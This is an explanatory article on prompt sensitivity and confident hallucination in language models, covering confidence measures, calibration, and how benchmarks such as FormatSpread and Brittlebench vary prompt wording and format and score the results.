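# Prompt sensitivity and confident hallucination in language models

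## Training data, prompts and the meanings of confidence

Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are very large statistical models that generate text. Developers fit them to existing text, much of it from the web. A model may give different answers to the same question when only the wording or layout changes, a weakness researchers call prompt sensitivity. It may also hallucinate, producing a plausible false statement in the same assured tone as a true one.

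A single question can show both prompt sensitivity and confident hallucination. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewords "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" A third version is "After Arthur Balfour, who became the British Prime Minister?" The correct answer to all three is Henry Campbell-Bannerman, who took office in December 1905. In a hypothetical case, a model answers "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" to the first two and "H. H. Asquith" to the third, with no "I think" or "possibly". Asquith did not become Prime Minister until 1908. Someone who typed only the third version would get a wrong answer and see no reason to check it.

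Real models do make such switches. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, correctly answering "Greek" to a question, then "film" to one paraphrase of it and "English" to another. The test was harsh because the researchers had trained a second model to write paraphrases that cause errors, and they told Qwen2.5-3B to give only the answer, which left no room for a hedge (wording that marks an answer as uncertain). The case shows that the switch can happen, but not how often ordinary users meet it.

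### From next-word prediction to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest phase of training, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true, or two sentences as equivalent. According to Cox and colleagues, training therefore directly teaches a mapping from token sequences to answers, while the answer to a question depends on its meaning. The three Balfour questions are different sequences, so a model has to learn that they are equivalent.

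After this phase, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. Many also train it on people's ratings of its responses.

The prompt is the text the model receives. It can include a question, instructions about the form of the answer, documents, and worked examples, which are sample questions with answers that show the model what to do without changing its parameters. Prompt format is the layout of this text, including its separators, capitalization, spacing, and order of parts.

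A change to a prompt is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer, and the information needed to find it, unchanged. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two rewordings of "Where is Paris located?" One substitutes synonyms ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?"), and the other is a paraphrase with a different sentence structure ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?"). Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change under such edits. One simple measure is the spread, the difference between the best and worst accuracy over a set of equivalent prompts. A model that scores 80% with one layout and 65% with another has a spread of 15 points.

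An underspecified question leaves out information needed to determine its answer. "Who was Prime Minister in 1905?" does not name a country, and even for Britain it has two right answers. If a model's answers to such a question vary, the problem may be with the question.

Chance can also change an answer. After the model computes its probabilities, the software has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature, T, has adjusted them. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all candidate tokens. Two candidates with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1 have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. With sampling on, the same prompt can produce Campbell-Bannerman on one run and Asquith on the next, so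 a tester who tries each wording only once cannot tell whether the wording or chance changed the answer. Yu and colleagues switched sampling off for the model under test for this reason.

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and count every difference in wording as a different answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model's responses across test conditions. The responses matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the researchers' labels for correctness and expressed doubt agreed 85% of the time.

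### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is a type of input that was rare or absent in the model's training data. Statistical learners tend to do best on inputs that resemble their training examples. They can do well on those inputs by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it.

The classic example in language, now dated, comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They suspected that programs were answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence occurred in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it also gives "yes" for "The doctor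 was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

The training set was public, so the researchers could check how strongly it favored the shortcut. They counted 2,158 sentence pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, about one in nine of the combined total. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a program could handle them with another shortcut. The researchers then tested four programs, including BERT, a leading model of the time, and all four did well on ordinary test pairs. On new pairs that the shortcut gets wrong, most accuracies were below 10%, where random guessing would give 50%. Adding pairs that contradict the shortcut to the training data made the failures less severe.

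These programs were tiny by present standards and did one task, so their scores provide little evidence about current chatbots. But the specific way in which the hard pairs were unfamiliar is still relevant. The pairs used ordinary words, and the researchers kept only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the training set in each relevant construction. However, the training set contained few examples that combined full word overlap with the answer "no". Shaib and colleagues look for a related shortcut in newer models, based on syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

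For most large models, nobody outside the developer can count how often each pattern occurs with each subject, because developers train on much of the web and often do not disclose the exact mix. Even OLMo 2, an open model family, had been trained on about 3 trillion tokens before Shaib and colleagues began their own training experiments on it. They note that testers may know which datasets went into a model and still be unable to obtain or compute these counts. They therefore treat good performance on a pattern as a sign that the pattern was familiar. This is practical, but if a wording is labeled unfamiliar because the model fails on it, unfamiliarity cannot also be used to explain the failure.

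Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. Almost any prompt of several sentences is new as an exact string, but its words, grammar and topic may all be common. "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" probably occurs somewhere in trillions of tokens of training data, though much less often than "Where is Paris located?" A reworded factual question is therefore more likely to be rare than new, and we can usually only guess how rare it is.

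Cox and colleagues nonetheless treat prompt sensitivity as a kind of generalisation error, in which the model has fitted particular token sequences without fully learning the meaning they share. Because they treat the model as a black box, they infer this from how its answers vary across paraphrases, without counting how often each paraphrase occurred in training. Their explanation is plausible, but the answers would also vary if the model had only weakly learned who followed Balfour and gave two candidates nearly equal probability, however common each wording was.

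### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues sorted 91 papers by their definition of the word. All had "hallucination" in their titles and came from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% counted any factual error, while 35% counted only confident or plausible ones. Another 21% used the word for output unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% used it for output that contradicts itself.

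A summary can be faithful to its source without being true. Suppose a user supplies a company history that gives the founding year as 1950, when the firm really opened in 1960. A summary that repeats 1950 is faithful but false, and correcting the year would make it true but unfaithful. Hallucination here means a conflict with facts about the world, unless otherwise stated.

Kim and colleagues would go further and reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no doubt. They surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. The distinction is useful, but if it is part of the definition, one can no longer ask what share of hallucinations express doubt. The wider definition allows that question, and "confident hallucination" can then name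 the narrower class of hallucinations that the model gives high probability, repeats when sampled again, or states without a hedge. Asquith in the invented example is also a known-answer error, a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly under another prompt.

### Three senses of confidence

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) uses the probability of the answer's first token and, separately, the gap between the two most probable first tokens. A model that gives "Henry" 48% and "Herbert" 46% is close to undecided, but greedy decoding will print "Henry" every time, and the reader won't see that "Herbert" was almost as likely.

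A language model assigns probability to a particular wording, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. A low probability for a correct answer may therefore mean only that the model assigns a higher one to a synonym. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), changing a correct answer from "devoted" to "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94.

Measuring agreement between repeated samples avoids part of this problem. The tester asks the same question several times with sampling on and groups the answers by meaning, so that "USA" and "The United States" count as one. Semantic entropy measures how divided the answers are. It is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that all mean Campbell-Bannerman give 0, nine against one give about 0.33, and five against five give about 0.69. Ten answers that all mean Asquith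 also give 0, so perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Samples from one wording can also agree perfectly while another wording yields a different answer, which a tester will see only by varying the wording.

Verbal confidence is the level of certainty expressed in a model's answer, either in words or as a number. Kim and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers and scores near zero when they declined to answer. Those low scores added no information beyond the refusal itself.

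Verbal confidence also depends on what the prompt permits. Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had initially got wrong and tried ten paraphrases of each. Under instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of these questions never drew a correct answer or an expression of doubt. When the researchers added one instruction that allowed "I don't know", the figure fell to 4%. Part of this drop comes from the counting method, since a single expression of doubt under any condition removed a question from the group. Still, a model may give a wrong answer without hedging because of its instructions, or because the test rewards guessing by giving no credit for abstention.

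One measure of a model's confidence cannot substitute for another. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compares probabilities derived from a model's possible continuations with probabilities that the same model writes out as text. The probabilities derived from continuations were more accurate on professional text, and the paper calls the two kinds "not interchangeable".

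### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. If it gives ten more at 60% confidence and six are right, that group has no gap, and the average gap over all twenty answers is 15 points.

Good calibration does not by itself help a reader find errors. If a model gave every answer 60% confidence and got 60% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Cox and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better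 than chance.

Simhi and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated, but they too use the word loosely. They looked at errors on questions that the models had answered correctly elsewhere. In one setting, about 20% of a small Mistral model's errors had a token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. This shift towards more confident errors is worrying, but showing a calibration gap in the strict sense would also require the number of correct answers at each level of confidence.

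When confidence is low, a model or the software around it can abstain, which means declining to answer and includes saying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions the model answered. A model that declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 6 of the other 60 wrong has a selective risk of 10%. Selective risk is useful only alongside the number of questions declined, because a model could reach 0% by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

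Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a wrong answer changes with the wording and whether the model signals that it may be wrong. A model that answered "Asquith" to all three Balfour questions without expressing doubt would show no prompt sensitivity but would mislead users. One that alternated between Asquith and Campbell-Bannerman, but added "I am not sure" each time, would be highly sensitive to wording and much less dangerous.

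## How tests of prompt sensitivity are built

A test of prompt sensitivity asks a model several versions of each question and compares the answers. The tester first chooses whether to vary the prompt format, the wording, the spelling, or the order of the answer options or worked examples. Everything else should stay the same, or the tester can't tell which change affected the answers.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a program that can apply 68 changes to a prompt, from 11 families, one at a time. Some are things users do by accident, such as doubling a space or dropping the apostrophe from "don't". Others replace American spellings with British ones, or Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look identical. One leaves the text unchanged as a control. Tran marks eight as unsuitable for testing prompt sensitivity because they alter the task, for instance by inserting hidden instructions.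 Researchers usually write their own code, so two studies that both report results for "typos" may have made quite different edits. A shared catalogue makes results easier to compare. The program can also reproduce ten changes from Brittlebench, a benchmark of how such edits affect models' scores.

The tester then produces the variants. Code can alter layout and spelling the same way every time. Rewording usually takes a person or a second language model, and either can change the meaning by accident. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, used between 4 and 15 human-written templates for each dataset. A template is a prompt with gaps where the software inserts each question.

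Some edits to a prompt require other changes. If the tester swaps options A and B, the answer key has to change too. If the tester relabels the options I and II, an instruction to "answer A or B" no longer makes sense.

Once the tester has checked that the variants keep the meaning, the model answers every question under every variant. The software can score the answers by comparing the model's text with the expected answer, or by checking which permitted answer the model assigns the highest probability. Researchers dispute how much of the measured sensitivity comes from the choice of scoring method.

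The results form a grid of questions and prompt formats. This invented example has four questions and three formats, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Format B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Format C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The spread is 25 points, but the model's answers to three of the four questions change between right and wrong across formats. Only question 3 is always answered correctly. Formats A and B have the same accuracy but different results on questions 2 and 4. Someone who saw only the last column might think A and B were interchangeable.

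### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called FormatSpread. The models tested are now old, but the design is still worth studying because it defines exactly which prompts count as equivalent.

The definition is a grammar, a set of rules for building formats. The basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields with a line break or a pair of vertical bars, and number the options in a list. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, even if they differ in capitals, separators, spacing or numbering style. "Passage: … Answer: …" is therefore equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not to "Text: … Answer: …", even though most people would treat "Passage"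 and "Text" alike. Additional rules exclude layouts that nobody would plausibly write, and the program updates the instruction when the option labels change.

The researchers applied this to 53 tasks in which the model picks from a short list of answers. They kept the worked examples and their order fixed for each task. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5.

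Running everything would be expensive. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, a single task needs 800,000 answers. But the spread depends only on the best and worst formats, so the program can stop spending effort on formats that are clearly neither. This resembles the problem of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one without playing them all equally. FormatSpread uses a standard method for such problems, Thompson sampling:

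1. For each format, the program keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible accuracy is. At the start every curve is centred on the accuracy x of the task's original format. Its two parameters are normally 5x / (1 − x) and 5.
2. The program draws one random value from each curve and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It runs that format on a small batch of new questions, then adds the number of right answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong ones to the second.
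4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used half the budget. It then searches for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest draw and keeping what it has already learned.

If the original format scores 60%, each curve starts with parameters 7.5 and 5. If the model then answers 14 of 20 questions correctly with the chosen format, that format's parameters become 21.5 and 11, and its estimated accuracy rises to 66%. Its curve also narrows, so later draws will stay closer to that estimate. The method keeps testing formats that might still be the best and soon stops testing poor ones.

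In the 800,000-answer example, the researchers could estimate the spread to within 2 points using 5% of the answers. In a separate comparison limited to 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4 points.

A simpler search would change one feature at a time and keep whatever helps. Sclar and colleagues tested whether this could work by making two small changes in a row and checking whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, as expected if the three accuracies were in random order. A small improvement therefore doesn't indicate which change to try next.

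With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, the well-known figure for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A single edit could still have a large effect. On a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the researchers ranked the permitted answers by probability. When they scored the text the model wrote, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%).

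The spread also depends on how many formats are tested. Adding formats can widen it but not narrow it, and the researchers estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats with LLaMA-2-70B, the median spread was 17.1 points and the maximum was 87.6. The difference between that median and the 7.5 above doesn't show that the larger model is more sensitive, because the number of formats differs so much.

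A format that suits one model may not suit another. The better of two formats on LLaMA-2-7B was also better on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, and on Falcon-7B 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format was better only 61% of the time. So testing every model with the same format may favor some of them. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other model ahead by at least 2 points.

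I think the weak agreement between models is the more important result, because it means that comparing models on a single format can be misleading, however carefully the format is chosen.

### Tests that vary the wording

FormatSpread varies a prompt's formatting but not its wording. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases of the instructions. Sadrieh reports that the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million evaluated instances, an average of over 8,000 for each pairing of model and task. The paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, so wording, like punctuation and capitals, can affect a single-prompt comparison.

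*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models perform with the least effective wording of a request. Its benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, compares equivalent versions of each request, according to Alkaeed's *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026). This is closer to ordinary chatbot use than applying a fixed template to a whole dataset. Sadrieh reports that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompts and 45.48 points higher with the best. Going from the 7B to the 70B model raised the average score, but the standard deviation across prompts also rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156.

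Tests of this size require many model runs. PromptEval, a method that Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, reduces the number. The tester fills in only a sample of the cells in the grid. A statistical model then estimates how good each prompt is and how hard each question is, and uses these estimates to predict the remaining cells. The method therefore estimates the whole distribution of accuracies, whereas FormatSpread estimates only the lowest and highest. The predictions for single cells will be poor if a prompt helps with some questions and hurts with others, but the estimated averages may still be good.

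### What the measures capture

Let s(q, p) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly under prompt p, and 0 if not. The accuracy a(p) is the average of s(q, p) over the questions. The most common measures use only these accuracies.

- Spread = max a(p) − min a(p), or 25 points in the grid above. It ignores every prompt except the best and the worst.
- Standard deviation = √[(1/k) Σ (a(p) − ā)²], where k is the number of prompts and ā is their mean accuracy. In the grid it is 11.8 points. It uses every prompt, but one disastrous prompt among a hundred good ones will barely affect it.
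- Worst-case accuracy = min a(p), or 50% in the grid. It shows how badly an unlucky choice of prompt can turn out, but not how likely that is.

None of the three can detect changes that cancel out. Tran reports a case where the edit swaps in words that people often confuse with the originals, such as "there" for "their". Accuracy hardly moved for any model tested, yet around fifty of each model's answers changed.

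Worst-case accuracy also has a stricter version, which takes the worst prompt separately for each question and averages min s(q, p) over the questions. In the grid this gives 25%, since the model answers only question 3 correctly in every format. The two versions can differ widely, so a report of "worst-case" performance has to state which one it uses. Adding prompts can lower the stricter figure but never raise it, and a model that made occasional errors at random would approach zero if the tester tried enough prompts.

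Sadrieh compares these two perspectives to test whether some prompts are bad regardless of the question. The local span is the average over questions of max s(q, p) − min s(q, p), and the global span is the ordinary spread. The interaction fraction is 1 − global span / local span. In the grid, the local span is 0.75 and the global span is 0.25, so the fraction is 0.67. It would be zero if the same prompt were best and the same prompt worst for every question. Across 11 datasets and four models that Sadrieh had trained further, the fraction averaged 54% and exceeded 70% on some datasets. It was only about 15% on HellaSwag, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. For the most part, then, users could not avoid the problem by learning which prompts are bad.

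Another of Sadrieh's measures, local variance, takes the variance of s(q, p) across prompts for each question and averages it over the questions. For the grid, it is 0.167. A question that the model always gets wrong has zero variance, so a model that gets every question wrong looks stable. Adding a fifth question that the model always got wrong would lower the grid's local variance to 0.133 without any improvement in the model. Sadrieh therefore also computes a conditional version that leaves out questions the model never gets right, and this would stay at 0.167.

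Some measures can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, use s = 1 − f / (n + 1), where n + 1 is the number of versions of an item, including the original, and f is the number of times the most common answer occurs. For question 1 in the grid, two of the three answers agree, so s is 1/3. For question 4, s is 1/3 if the two wrong answers are the same and 2/3 if they differ, a difference that is lost when answers are recorded only as ones and zeros. Lu and colleagues applied the formula to inputs in which software had replaced some of the words, which may change the meaning, so their scores do not measure prompt sensitivity alone. The formula works equally well for paraphrases.

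Errica and colleagues proposed two measures for classification tasks in *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2025). "Sensitivity" measures how much the predicted label for an item varies across rewordings. It does not need correct labels either, so it misses errors that are repeated across rewordings. "Consistency" compares items in the same class. It is low if, for example, rewording the instruction changes the predictions for some positive film reviews but not for others. This can help a developer find troublesome classes, but it has no obvious use for questions like the one about Balfour's successor, where the answers do not fall into a few classes.

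Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure something that the answers do not reveal. They mask the words of a question in every possible combination and record v = ln(p / (1 − p)) each time, where p is the probability of the correct answer. From these values they calculate interactions, the contributions that sets of words make only when all the words in the set are present. For two words, the interaction is

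I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning neither word has alone. They then change the prompt format, recalculate the interactions, and compute

|I₁ − I₂| / [(|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2]

for every interaction that is large under at least one of the two formats, after putting the values on a common scale. The average over interactions, pairs of formats and questions is the Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, or IPS.

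An interaction that stays the same contributes 0, and one that changes sign contributes 2, the maximum. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, one interaction went from 0.6242 to 0.6076 when the format changed. Putting those figures straight into the formula gives a contribution of about 0.03. Another interaction went from 0.5175 to −0.0594 and contributes 2. It would also contribute 2 if it had gone to −0.5175, so the measure does not distinguish slight reversals from complete ones.

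The 50 open models that Qin and colleagues tested had IPS scores between 1.27 and 1.75. Models with higher scores tended to change their answers more often, which is some evidence that IPS tracks what users would notice. But in the individual cases the researchers examined, 60–80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. This instability may be a weakness that would show up under other prompts, or it may be harmless. Some of it could also come from the masking, since masked sentences are unlike the text models normally read. The method also takes a lot of computation, because ten words have 1,024 masked combinations and the tester has to run them all again for each format.

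### Checking that the meaning stays the same

All these measures depend on the variants being equivalent. If a paraphrase changes the question, a different answer may be correct, but the test will still count the model as sensitive.

Sclar and colleagues change only the layout of a prompt, which largely avoids the risk of changing its meaning. Nobody has to check that each version still means the same thing, but the test leaves out most of the ways people's prompts differ.

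Sadrieh checked the templates by hand and discarded several kinds, including those that turned an item into a different task and those that were impossible to answer properly. One example of the latter was "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", for which the dataset expected "other location", an answer nobody could know to give without a list of the categories. A template like this lowers every model's worst-case score, making the models look more sensitive than they are.

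Hand-checking is slow, so many researchers automate it. Alkaeed replaced medical terms with synonyms, using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, to select replacements close to the original. In one example from the paper, "auscultation" becomes "stethoscope". Auscultation is the act of listening to sounds inside the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument used to do it. Embeddings are good at detecting closely related words like these, but the two are not synonyms.

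A language model can also judge whether an altered text keeps its original meaning. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts, three times each. It judged the meaning to be the same in all the pairs with changes to layout or padding, and in 74% of those with changes to individual words. The average over all the changes that Tran considers suitable for testing was 67%. It was 15% for changes that deliberately alter the content, so the model was not approving every pair.

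The 67% is harder to interpret. Tran plausibly attributes some of the low scores to the judge. For example, swapping letters for look-alikes scored poorly even though a human reader would recover the same meaning. But the judge can also err in the other direction. In one pair, "What is the capital of France" became a text beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge called them the same. All 313 pairs came from only six original texts. The judge is also a language model, so it may share the weakness under test. It would be sensible for people to read the pairs on which the model's answer changed, because a paraphrase that changed the meaning could be mistaken for evidence of prompt sensitivity.

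### Separating the prompt from chance

When a model samples its answers, chance alone can produce many of the changes between wordings. If it has a 60% chance of being right under each of two wordings and answers each once, it will get exactly one right 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Lu and colleagues found that measured sensitivity was higher when they sampled from the most probable tokens than when they used greedy decoding.

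Greedy decoding, which Sadrieh used, avoids this but can make a tiny effect look large. If a new wording lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%, the printed answer may change. The alternative is to sample many answers for each wording and check whether they differ more between wordings than between repeated samples of the same wording. This method would show the same change as a shift of about two points. Repeated sampling is better for measuring how much the wording affected the model, but greedy decoding is better if users will see greedy answers.

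The choice of questions also affects the spread by chance, especially because the spread compares only the highest and lowest scores. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 50% and each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 5 points on average. Using the same questions for every format, as is usual, should reduce this difference. A spread of 76 points is far too large to be due to chance, but a spread of 4 or 5 points may not mean much.

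Sclar and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether one model really beat another on the same 1,000 questions. The test ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If one model alone is right on 60 questions and the other alone on 30, the statistic is (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. In 76% of the cases where a change of format reversed the order of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, both the original lead and the reversed one were statistically significant, so most of those reversals were not due to chance.

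The test also works for two formats, but it compares their accuracies, not their answers. In the grid, format A is right and B wrong on one question, and the reverse is true on another, so the statistic is zero. It would still be zero on 1,000 questions if only A were right on 250 and only B were right on another 250, even though changing the format would change whether the model was right on half the questions.

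Sadrieh used a bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random 9,999 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two models each time. This indicates whether the difference would probably hold for other questions of the same kind. Because the templates stay fixed, the bootstrap can't show whether the difference would hold for other prompts.

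## What prompt-variation tests find, and how much is due to scoring

The 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found came from a model released in 2023. Several research groups have since tested whether newer models are less sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

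They made 15 kinds of change, in four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete stopwords (common words such as "of" and "to").
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o rewrite the question with different words, with a different sentence structure, or however it likes.

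The table lists each model's average accuracy on the unaltered questions, then the number of points it lost under the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Unaltered (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
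| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did the least harm to most models, and it raised the scores of both Llama-3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. GPT-5 is the exception. It lost 5.7 points, but with only six benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may be easier for another model to process because its wording is more standard. If so, tests that use these paraphrases would understate the effect of the wordings people use.

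The word-level results, by contrast, probably overstate prompt sensitivity. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, and few people make that many typos. Milder edits often had little effect. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.2 points, though they lowered GPT-5's by 3.7.

Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether 2,400 questions still had the same answers after typos were added, stopwords deleted, or words split or merged. It judged that the answer had changed for only five (0.2%). Three people also labeled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. If GPT-5 flagged equally few questions in that sample, nearly all the disagreements were over questions that only the people considered damaged, about 6% of the sample. If a model's accuracy on such questions fell from 80% to chance, its overall accuracy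 would fall by about 3 points. Damaged questions could therefore explain a fair part of the accuracy lost to these word-level changes, but probably not all of it.

A change to the prompt can also spoil an answer without affecting the model's understanding of the question. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken spellings into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code would not run.

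### Splitting the variance between questions and prompts

A model's results vary because some questions are harder than others and because some prompts work better than others. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question across prompts.

The invented grid of four questions and three formats in the previous section has a total variance of 0.222. Of this, 0.167 is variance within questions, which Sadrieh calls local variance, and the remaining 0.056 is variance between questions. The researchers divide the within-question variance by the total to get a brittleness score, which is 75% for this grid.

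The brittleness score was roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These scores are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because each prompt was run only once and that effect could not be separated from chance.

A brittleness score can be above 50% even when wording affects far fewer than half the answers. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right, whatever the prompt, and gets each of the other 10 right under half the prompts. The within-question variance is 0.025 out of a total of 0.0475, so the brittleness score is 53%, although wording affects only one question in ten. The score is high because the other 90 questions hardly vary in difficulty for this model.

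Prompts accounted for over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues similarly suggest that many models have become about equally good at these benchmarks, so differences in robustness stand out more. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is hard enough that guessing may also matter, since a model that doesn't know the answer can easily pick a different option when the prompt changes.

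The changes also affected comparisons between models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. To measure how far the order moved, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [K(K² − 1)],

where K is the number of models and d is the number of places each model moves. With six models, swapping two neighbors gives 0.94, and moving one model three places gives 0.66. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks. Many of the altered rankings may therefore be swaps between models with similar scores, but padding moved models further.

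### Changing words or sentence structure

In the paraphrase tests above, changing the words and changing the sentence structure had similarly small effects on most models. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found a much larger difference between the two effects. They tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (finding the answer in a Wikipedia passage) and AMEGA (writing answers to medical questions).

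Llama-3.3-70B produced both sets of variants. For the first, it replaced words with synonyms. For the second, it made one of the structural changes that a grammar parser had identified as possible for the sentence, such as turning active into passive. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and the structural changes by 1.6. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, where scores for word overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.4 and 2.7 points. On AMEGA, which has a maximum score of 50, the losses were 1.3 and 0.5 points.

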